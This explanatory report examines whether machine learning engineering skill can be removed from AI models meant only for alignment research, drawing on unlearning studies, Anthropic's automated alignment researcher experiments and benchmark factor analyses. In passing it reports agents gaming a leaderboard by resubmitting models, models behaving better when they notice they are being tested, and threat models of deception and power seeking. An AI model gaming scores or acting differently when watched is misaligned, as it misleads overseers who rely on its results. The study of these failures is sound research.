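# Removing machine learning engineering skill from AI systems meant only for alignment research

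## What would it mean to remove machine learning engineering skill, and why do it?

Capability removal means making an AI model bad at one thing while leaving it good at the rest. Most work so far has tried to remove private data that a model has memorised, or dangerous knowledge such as how to make a virus more lethal. A newer suggestion is to apply it to AI research. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and several proposals would slow or forbid this. The same systems could also help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and no others. One way to get that help without speeding up AI development would be to build a model that is good at alignment research but poor at machine learning engineering, meaning the ability to make AI training cheaper, faster or more effective.

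No published experiment appears to have tried removing machine learning engineering skill. The available evidence comes from removing capabilities in medicine, virology, cybersecurity and coding, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to machine learning engineering.

### The motive

The proposal responds to a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses gains in its own capabilities to improve itself further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow capability gains so that risk prevention can catch up.

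People who want to slow recursive self-improvement disagree about how strict the limits should be. In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill that would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. In the same week, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits on companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included "speed limits" on it among five principles for legislation. He suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's voluntary limit is shorter.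 The company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at developing future models until 14 days after training it, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports.

A waiting period of this kind is a rule about how a model is used, so somebody has to apply it project by project. That could be difficult, because a script that halves the cost of an alignment experiment this week may halve the cost of a training run the week after, and the model that wrote it is equally able to help with either. If the model lacked the engineering skill, much less would depend on how people judge a project's purpose.

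Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the two aims "safety progress" and "capability restraint". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back capability development when safety requires it. A model that is good at AI research ordinarily helps with the first but threatens the second. Removing only its machine learning engineering skill is an attempt to get both from one system. This works only if a rule also prevents the developer from using an untreated copy of the model for the next training run.

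### The two sets of skills

The alignment side covers three kinds of work. Conceptual alignment work studies, mainly through argument rather than experiment, how AI systems could come to pursue unwanted goals and what would prevent it. A typical task is writing a threat model. The author might argue that a system rewarded for pleasing human graders could learn to hide its mistakes from them, then describe which signs would appear first. Auditing means examining a trained model's behaviour or internals for unwanted goals or tendencies. To find out whether someone trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, an auditor might question it, search its training data and examine the network's internal activity as it answers. Evaluation design means devising tests of what a model can do or is inclined to do. A test for deception, for example, needs a situation where the model has something to gain from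 a false statement, and a way to tell a lie from an honest error.

On the engineering side the tasks look different, at least from a distance:

- Speeding up a pretraining run. An engineer finds that the chips sit idle a third of the time waiting for data, or that the arithmetic can run at lower precision without harm, and the same model comes out for less money.
- Designing a new attention mechanism. Attention is the part of a language model that computes how much each earlier word should count in predicting the next. In its standard form the cost grows with the square of the text's length, so a cheaper design that works as well is worth a great deal.
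- Debugging distributed training, in which thousands of chips share one run. The run stalls, or its error rate jumps overnight, and someone has to find out whether the cause is a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a mistake in how the chips combine their results.

Threat models, a topic in alignment research, seem to have little in common with attention mechanisms, a topic in machine learning engineering. Auditing and debugging are more alike, because both involve reading code and logs, guessing what is happening inside a network, and running a small experiment to check. Two skills are entangled when they rely on the same knowledge or the same parts of the AI system's network, so that removing one damages the other. The proposal depends on how entangled alignment research and machine learning engineering are.

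### Where a skill sits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. In post-training, developers make the model useful and well behaved, using example answers, human ratings and tasks whose results a computer can check. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of material. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. Machine learning engineering skill presumably comes from both stages, first from papers and public code in pretraining and then from long practice on programming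 tasks in post-training.

A developer can remove a model's machine learning engineering skill, suppress it, or restrict access to the model. Removal means the weights no longer contain the skill. Suppression leaves the skill in the weights but stops the model from showing it, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. Access restrictions leave the model unchanged and limit who may use it and for what, through account checks, filters on questions and answers, or monitoring.

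*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods by whether they act on the training data, the weights, or the system around the finished model. Data filtering leaves selected material out of training. Gradient routing makes selected material change only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a piece of knowledge or a skill. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold a skill, and steering does something similar by altering the network's internal signals while it runs. Anthropic's safeguard on frontier model development is an attempt to make a model withhold a skill. Siddiqui and colleagues judge that training on example answers or human preferences mainly suppresses skills. Data-based methods and unlearning may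 actually remove them, but recent findings of leftover traces in unlearned models have put even that in doubt.

How much the difference between removal and suppression matters depends on the threat the developer is worried about. Suppression with some monitoring may be enough against an employee in a hurry. It protects much less against a thief who has copied the weights and has time to fine-tune them. If the developer is worried that the model itself might do engineering work nobody asked for, suppression still leaves a risk, because the model might still use a skill that remains in its weights.

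### Measuring a removal

Any attempt to remove the skill requires two sets of material or tasks. The forget set covers what the model should become bad at, here pretraining speed-ups, new architectures, optimisers (the rules that adjust weights during training) and distributed-training faults. The retain set covers what it should stay good at, which means threat models, audits and test designs, along with the ordinary reading, writing and reasoning they require. Whoever writes these lists settles much of the argument about what to remove, because they have to decide, for instance, whether fine-tuning a small model for an auditing experiment belongs in the forget set or the retain set.

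A low score on the forget set shows only that the model does not display the skill. Relearning is a stronger test, in which the model gets a small amount of further training to see whether the skill comes back. If it returns after a few hundred examples, when a model that never had the skill would need far more, then the skill was still in the weights.

Compute slowdown expresses the result as a single number. It is how many times less training compute an ordinary model would need to match the treated model on the forget set:

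slowdown = (compute used to train the treated model) ÷ (compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same forget-set score)

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses some removal method when training a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the model then solves 60 of 300 machine learning engineering tasks. Among ordinary models built to the same recipe at various sizes, the one that also solves 60 took 10²⁴ operations to train. The slowdown is 100-fold, meaning that the developer's model is only as good at these tasks as an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the compute.

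A 100-fold reduction means that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations has the machine learning engineering skill of an ordinary 10²⁴ model. It does not mean that the model works 100 times more slowly, or that AI progress using it would take 100 times as long. The model also has to be tested on the retain set, the skills the developer wants to keep. If it matches an ordinary 10²⁶ model on audits and threat models, the removal was selective. If it has fallen to the level of a 10²⁴ model on those tasks too, the developer has paid to train a large model that performs like a small one. The reduction is relative to the model's training compute. If the next generation takes 10²⁸ operations and the method again achieves a 100-fold reduction, the new model will have the engineering skill of an ordinary 10²⁶ model, which may already be more than anyone wanted to allow.

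### Two ways to fail

Removing engineering skill can also reduce alignment ability, and some of this loss arguably follows from the definition of unlearning. In the strict sense, machine unlearning means producing a model approximately equivalent to one retrained on R = D∖F, the full training data D without the forget set F. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that if a model retrained without F would also lack some other ability, a properly unlearned model must lack it too. On this view, a method designed to preserve that ability is suppression or editing, though it may be very useful.

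If reading thousands of papers on optimisers is part of what makes a model good at finding hidden goals, then a model that never read them will be a worse auditor, and a strict definition of unlearning requires accepting that loss. The proposal's supporters can use a looser definition, because they want a model with certain abilities and not others, whether or not it matches a retrained model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for example, also counts selective suppression of knowledge as unlearning. But a looser definition gives less assurance that the skill has left the weights.

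Removal can also be incomplete or temporary. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "under-forgetting" for knowledge that resurfaces when the question is paraphrased or indirect, and finds that existing benchmarks miss it. For example, a model might fail when asked for a faster attention mechanism, but produce the essential trick when asked to cut the memory use of a physics simulation. Even if the skill is removed, a little fine-tuning might restore it, or the model might work it out again from the mathematics and programming it was allowed to keep.

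A single removal can take both too much and too little, leaving a model that is worse at auditing but regains its engineering skill after an afternoon of training. Taking too little is harder to notice. Researchers will soon complain about a weakened assistant, but a dormant skill looks the same as an absent one until somebody tests for it.

### Where the idea comes from

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the general case in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (December 2023) that models in high-stakes uses should know what they need for the job and little else. He argued this partly because nobody can list every failure in advance, and a model without surplus abilities has fewer unforeseen ways to fail. He distinguished passive scoping, which makes a model incapable of anything outside its task, from active scoping, which removes specific abilities and leaves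 the rest. Either approach could produce an alignment-only model, but active scoping looks more natural because alignment research is so broad.

Casper also wanted a scoped model to withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training), fine-tuning on small amounts of data, and attempts to teach it the missing material within a single conversation, all without getting worse at neighbouring tasks. His running example was a model that knew nothing useful for bioterrorism but could still pass a school biology exam. He divided what one might remove into facts, tendencies and skills, and knew of little work on editing skills. The skills category came from a reader, Thomas Kwa, whose comment under the post listed the ability to self-improve among the things one might eventually want to remove, an idea close to the present proposal.

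Small-scale work on removing skills has since begun. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Cheng and Amiri with the first unlearning framework aimed at a specific skill, the use of a particular software tool. Machine learning engineering lacks the clear boundary that a single tool has. Casper went on to work on filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses filtering to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download.

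*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) came closer to a specification. It imagined a developer training one model and deriving variants that know or do not know certain things. It also described a relearning test from Roger's work with Aghyad Deeb. The test takes a set of unrelated facts that a model should have lost, retrains the model on some of them, and checks whether it recovers the others. Because the facts are unrelated, retraining on some cannot teach the others, so any recovery must come from information still in the weights. No unlearning technique that Roger and Deeb tried came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts.

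That result is about facts, and it only partly applies to engineering. Deeb and Roger dropped the questions that tested skills from one of their datasets so that the training questions wouldn't give away the answers to the others. This problem is hard to avoid with skills, because someone who practises on ten debugging tasks gets better at the eleventh. Roger nevertheless thought the approach could extend to most skills, because they also depend on pieces of information. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a model could lose as it might lose a date. Losing it would make an alignment-only model worse at engineering, but also worse at auditing, which requires Python too.

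His list of what to remove includes virology, most facts about the model's own situation, known software vulnerabilities, and everything about how a misaligned AI could gain power, including the concept of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. He made an exception to the last item for AIs that work on such failures, such as those doing conceptual alignment research. He expected models to defeat removal by using permitted knowledge for forbidden ends and by rediscovering what was missing, which gets easier as they improve. The list is open-ended and mostly concerns what an AI could use to seize power, and it does not mention machine learning engineering. The exception establishes that an AI doing alignment research has to know how AI systems go wrong, but leaves open how much it has to know about building them.

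## How much alignment research can be done without machine learning engineering?

Most of the time spent on alignment research goes to work that resembles ordinary machine learning. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team that aimed to align superhuman systems, divided the tasks he hoped to hand to AI into two groups. The first was engineering, which meant writing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second was everything specific to alignment, from choosing a research direction to deciding what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, and wanted alignment teams to work on automating the rest.

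An alignment-only model would leave the engineering to someone else and do the rest. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now produced almost all research code there and that decisions depending on research taste took up only a very small fraction of the team's time. Even if those decisions took up a fifth of the time, a model that made them instantly, while people did everything else at the old pace, would make the research at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times as fast. For a hundredfold gain, it would have to do 99 per cent of the work, which is roughly what Leike had in mind in 2023.

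The hours spent on engineering can be a misleading measure of how much alignment research depends on it, because one well-chosen experiment may replace months of badly chosen ones. The need for engineering also varies, and some kinds of alignment work require hardly any.

### Arguments, tests and conversations

Conceptual alignment work needs the least machine learning engineering. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's examples include criticizing alignment methods that nobody can test yet, trying to define agency more exactly, and developing threat models and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use). None of this requires a training run, though some of it requires knowing what training does. For example, an argument that a model might learn to behave well only while someone is watching depends on which behaviour training rewards and which it leaves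 alone. A researcher can learn that from a textbook without knowing how to run training efficiently on ten thousand chips. To preserve the ability to do this work, removing engineering skill from an AI system would have to leave such textbook knowledge intact.

Evaluation design adds some code and a good deal of statistics. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) needed tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. They dropped a test if the model already scored above 0.9, which left too little room for improvement, or below 0.05, which might mean the model couldn't do the task at all. They required at least 25 independently graded items and read about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before admitting a test.

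Chen and colleagues also had to work out what their tests would miss. To make sure that a cure for misbehaviour didn't damage a model's general abilities, they rejected any method that pushed the model's 95 per cent confidence interval on a capability test entirely below the original model's. Two of the three capability tests had 200 questions. A model that gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right has an interval of about 6 points on either side (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.064), so two such intervals separate only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every one passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed. A model meant for alignment research has to keep its knowledge of statistics to do this kind of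 calculation, even though an engineer comparing two optimisers needs the same knowledge to tell a better one from a lucky run.

Behavioural auditing takes place mostly in conversation. *Alignment is not solved* describes an automated form in which an auditing agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Chen and colleagues used a tool of this kind, Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The auditor invented a new situation for each failure and talked to the target for one, three or five turns, and the judge scored the worst behaviour it saw on a scale from 1 to 10. Once the software exists, an auditor has to imagine how models go wrong and understand how people talk, but it doesn't need to know how to train a model.

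Leike calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, although a very imperfect one. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which may make them behave better than usual. Anthropic examined the network's internals to estimate how much this affected behavior, and for Opus 4.5 it found and removed a training dataset that had caused much of the model's awareness of being tested. A purely conversational auditor might have suspected the problem, but following it up took skills from further along the scale.

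### Interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is much closer to engineering. Carlsmith cites work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a model reasoned backwards to a false answer while appearing to work it out, then altered the model's internal features to check the explanation. Researchers doing this must know what each part of the network computes and write code that reads and changes its signals during a run. They often also train small auxiliary networks to make the signals readable.

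Anyone who understands attention well enough to trace a false answer through it knows much of what is needed to design a more efficient attention mechanism. The design work also requires knowing, for instance, how the arithmetic maps onto particular chips and whether a trick that works in a small model still works in a large one. A very precise removal might take out only this additional knowledge, but a rough one would also take out the shared knowledge and badly damage interpretability work.

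### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Training interventions change a model's weights to improve its behaviour, and research on them overlaps almost completely with machine learning engineering. Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, built the most thorough test so far of whether AI can do this research by itself. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of the ten failures. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a target model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

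The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that didn't improve the score on one of them scored zero overall. They never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

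Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the stated goal), 82 per cent for deception and 79 per cent for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The figures were 67 per cent for jailbreaks, 60 for social bias, 57 for privacy violations, 41 for power seeking, 40 for hallucination and 39 for concealing uncertainty. The lowest figure was 26 per cent, for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

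Those are scores on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. On another benchmark, which the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. Petri audits also found less misbehaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation. But the largest models in these transfer tests had about 14 billion parameters, and none of them was later trained at length on other tasks, which might undo the improvement.

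For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, which makes the agents' margin hard to interpret. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

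The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from those attempts.

The agents proposed ordinary post-training methods. For power seeking, 95 per cent of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One agent added an entry to the shared survey on how to fine-tune a model without making it forget its general skills, including the loss function and learning rate. A company could use the same method unchanged to improve a programming assistant.

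*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark called PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune small language models to answer questions better. If a sycophancy test replaced the questions, the task would be nearly the same as the one Chen and colleagues set. The two tasks differ in what the score measures, but a model that has lost the skill of raising one score by training would presumably struggle to raise the other.

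A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to what an alignment-only model could do. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. This time the agent could only write training data and could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

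Writing examples of good behaviour depends more on understanding behaviour than on understanding optimisers, so a treated model might manage it while ordinary software ran the training. But the training method matters too. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the data or the training objective in one of the small-model runs, the objective mattered more. Published pipelines also use hundreds of times as many examples as the 2,400 available to the agent, so an agent that gets close to the released model's score has found a more effective way to train. Finding such methods is part of the skill the proposal would remove.

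### Where the cut would fall

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of work draws on each skill. Nobody has measured this.

| Kind of work | Coding | Statistics | Experiment design | Knowledge of architectures | Running training | If engineering skill goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Hardly any | Little | Some | In outline | None | Mostly survives |
| Evaluation design | Some | A lot | A lot | Little | Little | Survives if statistics does |
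| Behavioural auditing | Some | Some | A lot | Little | None | Mostly survives |
| Interpretability | A lot | Some | A lot | A lot | Some, on a small scale | Badly weakened |
| Training interventions | A lot | A lot | A lot | Some | A lot | Mostly lost |

The easiest division to make is between the skills needed for behavioural auditing and those needed for interpretability. A model with only the auditing skills could write threat models, design tests and question other models at length. It could find out that another model deceives people, but it would be little help in finding the cause or training the deception away.

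Thirty minutes of fine-tuning on one chip involves no distributed training, pretraining or new architecture, so a developer could divide the skill more finely, by scale, with small fine-tuning jobs in the retain set and large-scale work in the forget set. This would preserve most of what Chen and colleagues automated. But the model would also keep a working knowledge of losses, learning rates and training data, from which the large-scale skill might be easier to recover. Post-training is also a major source of new capabilities, so leaving the model able to do it would give up much of the restriction.

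### Engineering without judgement

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues did not give their agent a score to raise. They gave it the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the original authors to grade its work. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far anyone can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model usually handles.

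The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as in the main experiments of the other study, and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and rented chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing and restarting. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

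The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 (a reject) and the other 1 (a strong reject). The agent that wrote the personas paper had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent spent less than half of its API budget.

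Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the authors made later. But the agents gave a fatal weakness in the data about the same weight as a minor one, and added caveats when they should have started again. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Still, the two studies' results are consistent, and they are discouraging for anyone who wants an alignment-only model. Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' first ideas when it could use a score to compare methods, but did unpublishable work when it had to decide for itself what would count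 as an answer. An alignment-only model would need nearly the opposite strengths. Removing the engineering skill from a model like Opus 4.8 would leave it relying on its weaker ability, deciding what counts as an answer.

An alignment-only model built today would probably make a good critic and discussion partner. The paper praises the agents' literature reviews and reports that their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. Leike reports that every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 has passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to applicants, and Carlsmith finds current models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. Whether an alignment-only model could become a good researcher depends on whether developers can train judgement directly. Leike admits that his team worked on hard, fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress.

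### Carlsmith, Leike and Yudkowsky

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people check it. They can check empirical work by testing its predictions in experiments, but they can check conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it. The division doesn't depend on the skills used to do the work. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

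He doesn't argue for a particular balance of effort between the two, but he is more optimistic about automating empirical research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. Automated experimenters could also help people get trustworthy conceptual work from AI, for instance by testing whether a debate between two models leads an ignorant judge to the right answer. An alignment-only model would be poor at these experiments, even though the conceptual work it does best is the hardest to check.

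Supporters of removal can reply with another of Carlsmith's observations, that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. If so, a model that lost only the skills for large-scale experiments could still help with most alignment experiments. Carlsmith warns that this may not last. If ordinary pretraining turns out to produce models that scheme against their developers, alignment researchers would have to experiment with pretraining itself, and the model couldn't help them when they most needed it.

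Leike's argument in *Alignment is not solved* favours keeping engineering skill in these systems. He argues that a team whose engineering is fully automated will get far more done even if AI never acquires good research taste, and that models can make up for poor taste by trying many things and repeating the interesting results. He also mentions an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

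In a 2023 conversation with Filan, he raised the objection that a system good enough for this could also make training more efficient. He answered that large training runs take months, during which the system would already be helping with alignment, and that alignment would gain more from equal help because it has fewer people. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and each side gets AI labour equivalent to another 1,000 people. Total labour then grows elevenfold in alignment but only doubles in capabilities.

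However, AI might not help alignment and capabilities research equally. OpenAI had at that time committed 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligence. If AI labour followed the same split, capabilities research would get another 4,000 workers and grow fivefold. Alignment research would still grow by a larger proportion, but it would have less time, and that worries people who want to slow recursive self-improvement. Leike now shares some of that worry. He wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun and might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

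He also argued in 2023 that developers can accept a larger loss of ability in an automated alignment researcher than in a chatbot. A chatbot that is safer but less capable loses customers, whereas an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who built it. He was defending training methods that sacrifice some performance, but the argument supports removing engineering skill equally well, provided that the model keeps enough ability to be worth using.

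Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, thinks the danger lies in alignment work itself. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, he says that to solve alignment, an AI would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security, adversarial situations, and the detailed ways in which AI could fail. "There's just so many dangerous domains you've got to operate in to do alignment," he says. He would rather use AI for biology, to make people more intelligent, though he expects that to end in disaster too.

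On Yudkowsky's view, removal fails for two reasons. AI design comes first on his list, so a model without it couldn't solve the problem, and a model that kept everything else would still be dangerous. Small experiments don't reassure him either. In a list of dangers published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he complains that researchers will have only crude methods when they face the first attempt that really matters.

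In the interview with Filan, Leike replied that the AI can do small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and people can combine the results, so it doesn't need to take on the whole problem. A system that only has to do well over the next few thousand words needs no long-term goals. Filan objected that nobody can choose a good next experiment without the larger aim in mind. Leike agreed, but said people could describe the aim in the prompt and judge each suggestion as it came, without training the system to pursue a goal over years.

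Carlsmith concedes that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science does. He points out that current models' training data already covers all of them, so using these models for alignment adds only a limited risk, which he thinks is worth taking. Excluding the subjects entirely would depart greatly from the usual practice of pretraining on internet text. The more modest alignment-only model would still reason about deception and computer security, because its work requires it, and would be safer than an ordinary model only in being less able to build its successor.

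## Does the link between the two skills across models show that they cannot be separated?

AI models that do well on one hard test tend to do well on most others. This correlation is the statistical case against an alignment-only model. If a single general ability explains every score, a model that can find another model's hidden goals can also speed up that model's training, and a developer can only raise or lower both skills together.

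The pattern is well established. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a median correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The correlation was almost as high between tests from different categories (0.68) as between tests from the same category (0.79).

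Factor analysis and related methods estimate how much of this a single underlying quantity could account for. From a table of each model's score on each test, they calculate one number per model that captures as much as possible of the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance. The figure is almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 81.5 per cent in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models in six creative domains. Krakauer found 90 per cent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. He notes that the equivalent factor in people typically explains 40 to 60 per cent. The figure is about half in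 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a more varied set of tests, including video and computer use.

None of these studies scored models on alignment research. Epoch AI's data does include a test of machine learning engineering, WeirdML, in which models write code to learn from unusual datasets. Its weight in the general component is 0.26, within the range of 0.19 to 0.30 for the twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks. On this evidence, machine learning engineering follows general ability about as closely as other hard tasks do.

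### Safety benchmarks and general capability

An older study, *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), comes nearest to measuring the alignment side. They tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in those results. They then correlated the score with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

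Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. It was only 0.20 for one measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For resisting sycophancy it was −0.67, meaning that more capable chat models tended to give in to users more.

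Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge are likely to follow capability more closely than scores on tests of how a model tends to behave. Skill at alignment research is mostly knowledge and reasoning, so it presumably follows capability closely too. But their study measured how safe the models were, not how well they could study safety, and a sycophantic model might still write an excellent test for sycophancy.

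One of their strongest correlations involves a capability that people have tried hard to remove. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Scores on the biology section had a correlation of 0.875 with general capability, stronger than for ETHICS or TruthfulQA. Researchers use WMDP to evaluate unlearning and similar methods, but this correlation comes from models that had not been treated with those methods, so it can't show whether they work.

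### Two skills with a correlation of 0.9

A small calculation shows how closely two separable skills can be correlated. Suppose that a model's auditing score A and engineering score E are each the sum of a general part g, which both scores share, and a part of their own:

A = g + a
E = g + e

Across many models, g has a variance of 9, a and e each have a variance of 1, and the three parts vary independently. Each score then has a variance of 10, and the two scores have a covariance of 9, all of it from g. The correlation is

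9 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.9

A single factor would explain 95 per cent of the variance in these two scores, more than in any of the studies above. Yet if a developer lowers one model's e by 3, its engineering score falls by 3 and its auditing score doesn't change. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this structure, a general factor plus independent specific ones, as a bifactor model. It calls this an unlikely picture of human abilities, which probably overlap more.

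Even with a variance of 1, there could be a lot of engineering skill to remove, because variance measures how much models differ in a skill, not how much of it they have. Almost every large model knows Python's syntax, so this knowledge contributes hardly anything to the differences between their scores, yet a model that lost it would fail most coding tests. Developers also train on much the same machine learning papers and public code, so their models could all have a large and nearly equal amount of engineering knowledge, which would barely show up in a factor analysis.

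The same correlation can arise in a way that makes separation impossible. Suppose that auditing uses engineering as an input:

A = 0.9E + u

Here E again has a variance of 10, and u, everything else that auditing requires, has a variance of 1.9 and is independent of E. The variance of A is 0.81 × 10 + 1.9 = 10, and its covariance with E is 0.9 × 10 = 9. These figures are the same as in the first case, but now lowering the engineering score by 3 lowers the auditing score by 2.7. A developer could not tell which case applies from any analysis of the correlations.

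Which case applies probably varies by task. Interpretability should resemble the second case, while conceptual argument should be closer to the first. Even in the first case, a developer can remove only the engineering skill contained in e. Any further reduction has to come out of g, which also weakens auditing.

### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that take separate work to improve, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but removing only engineering skill would be feasible only in the contingent one.

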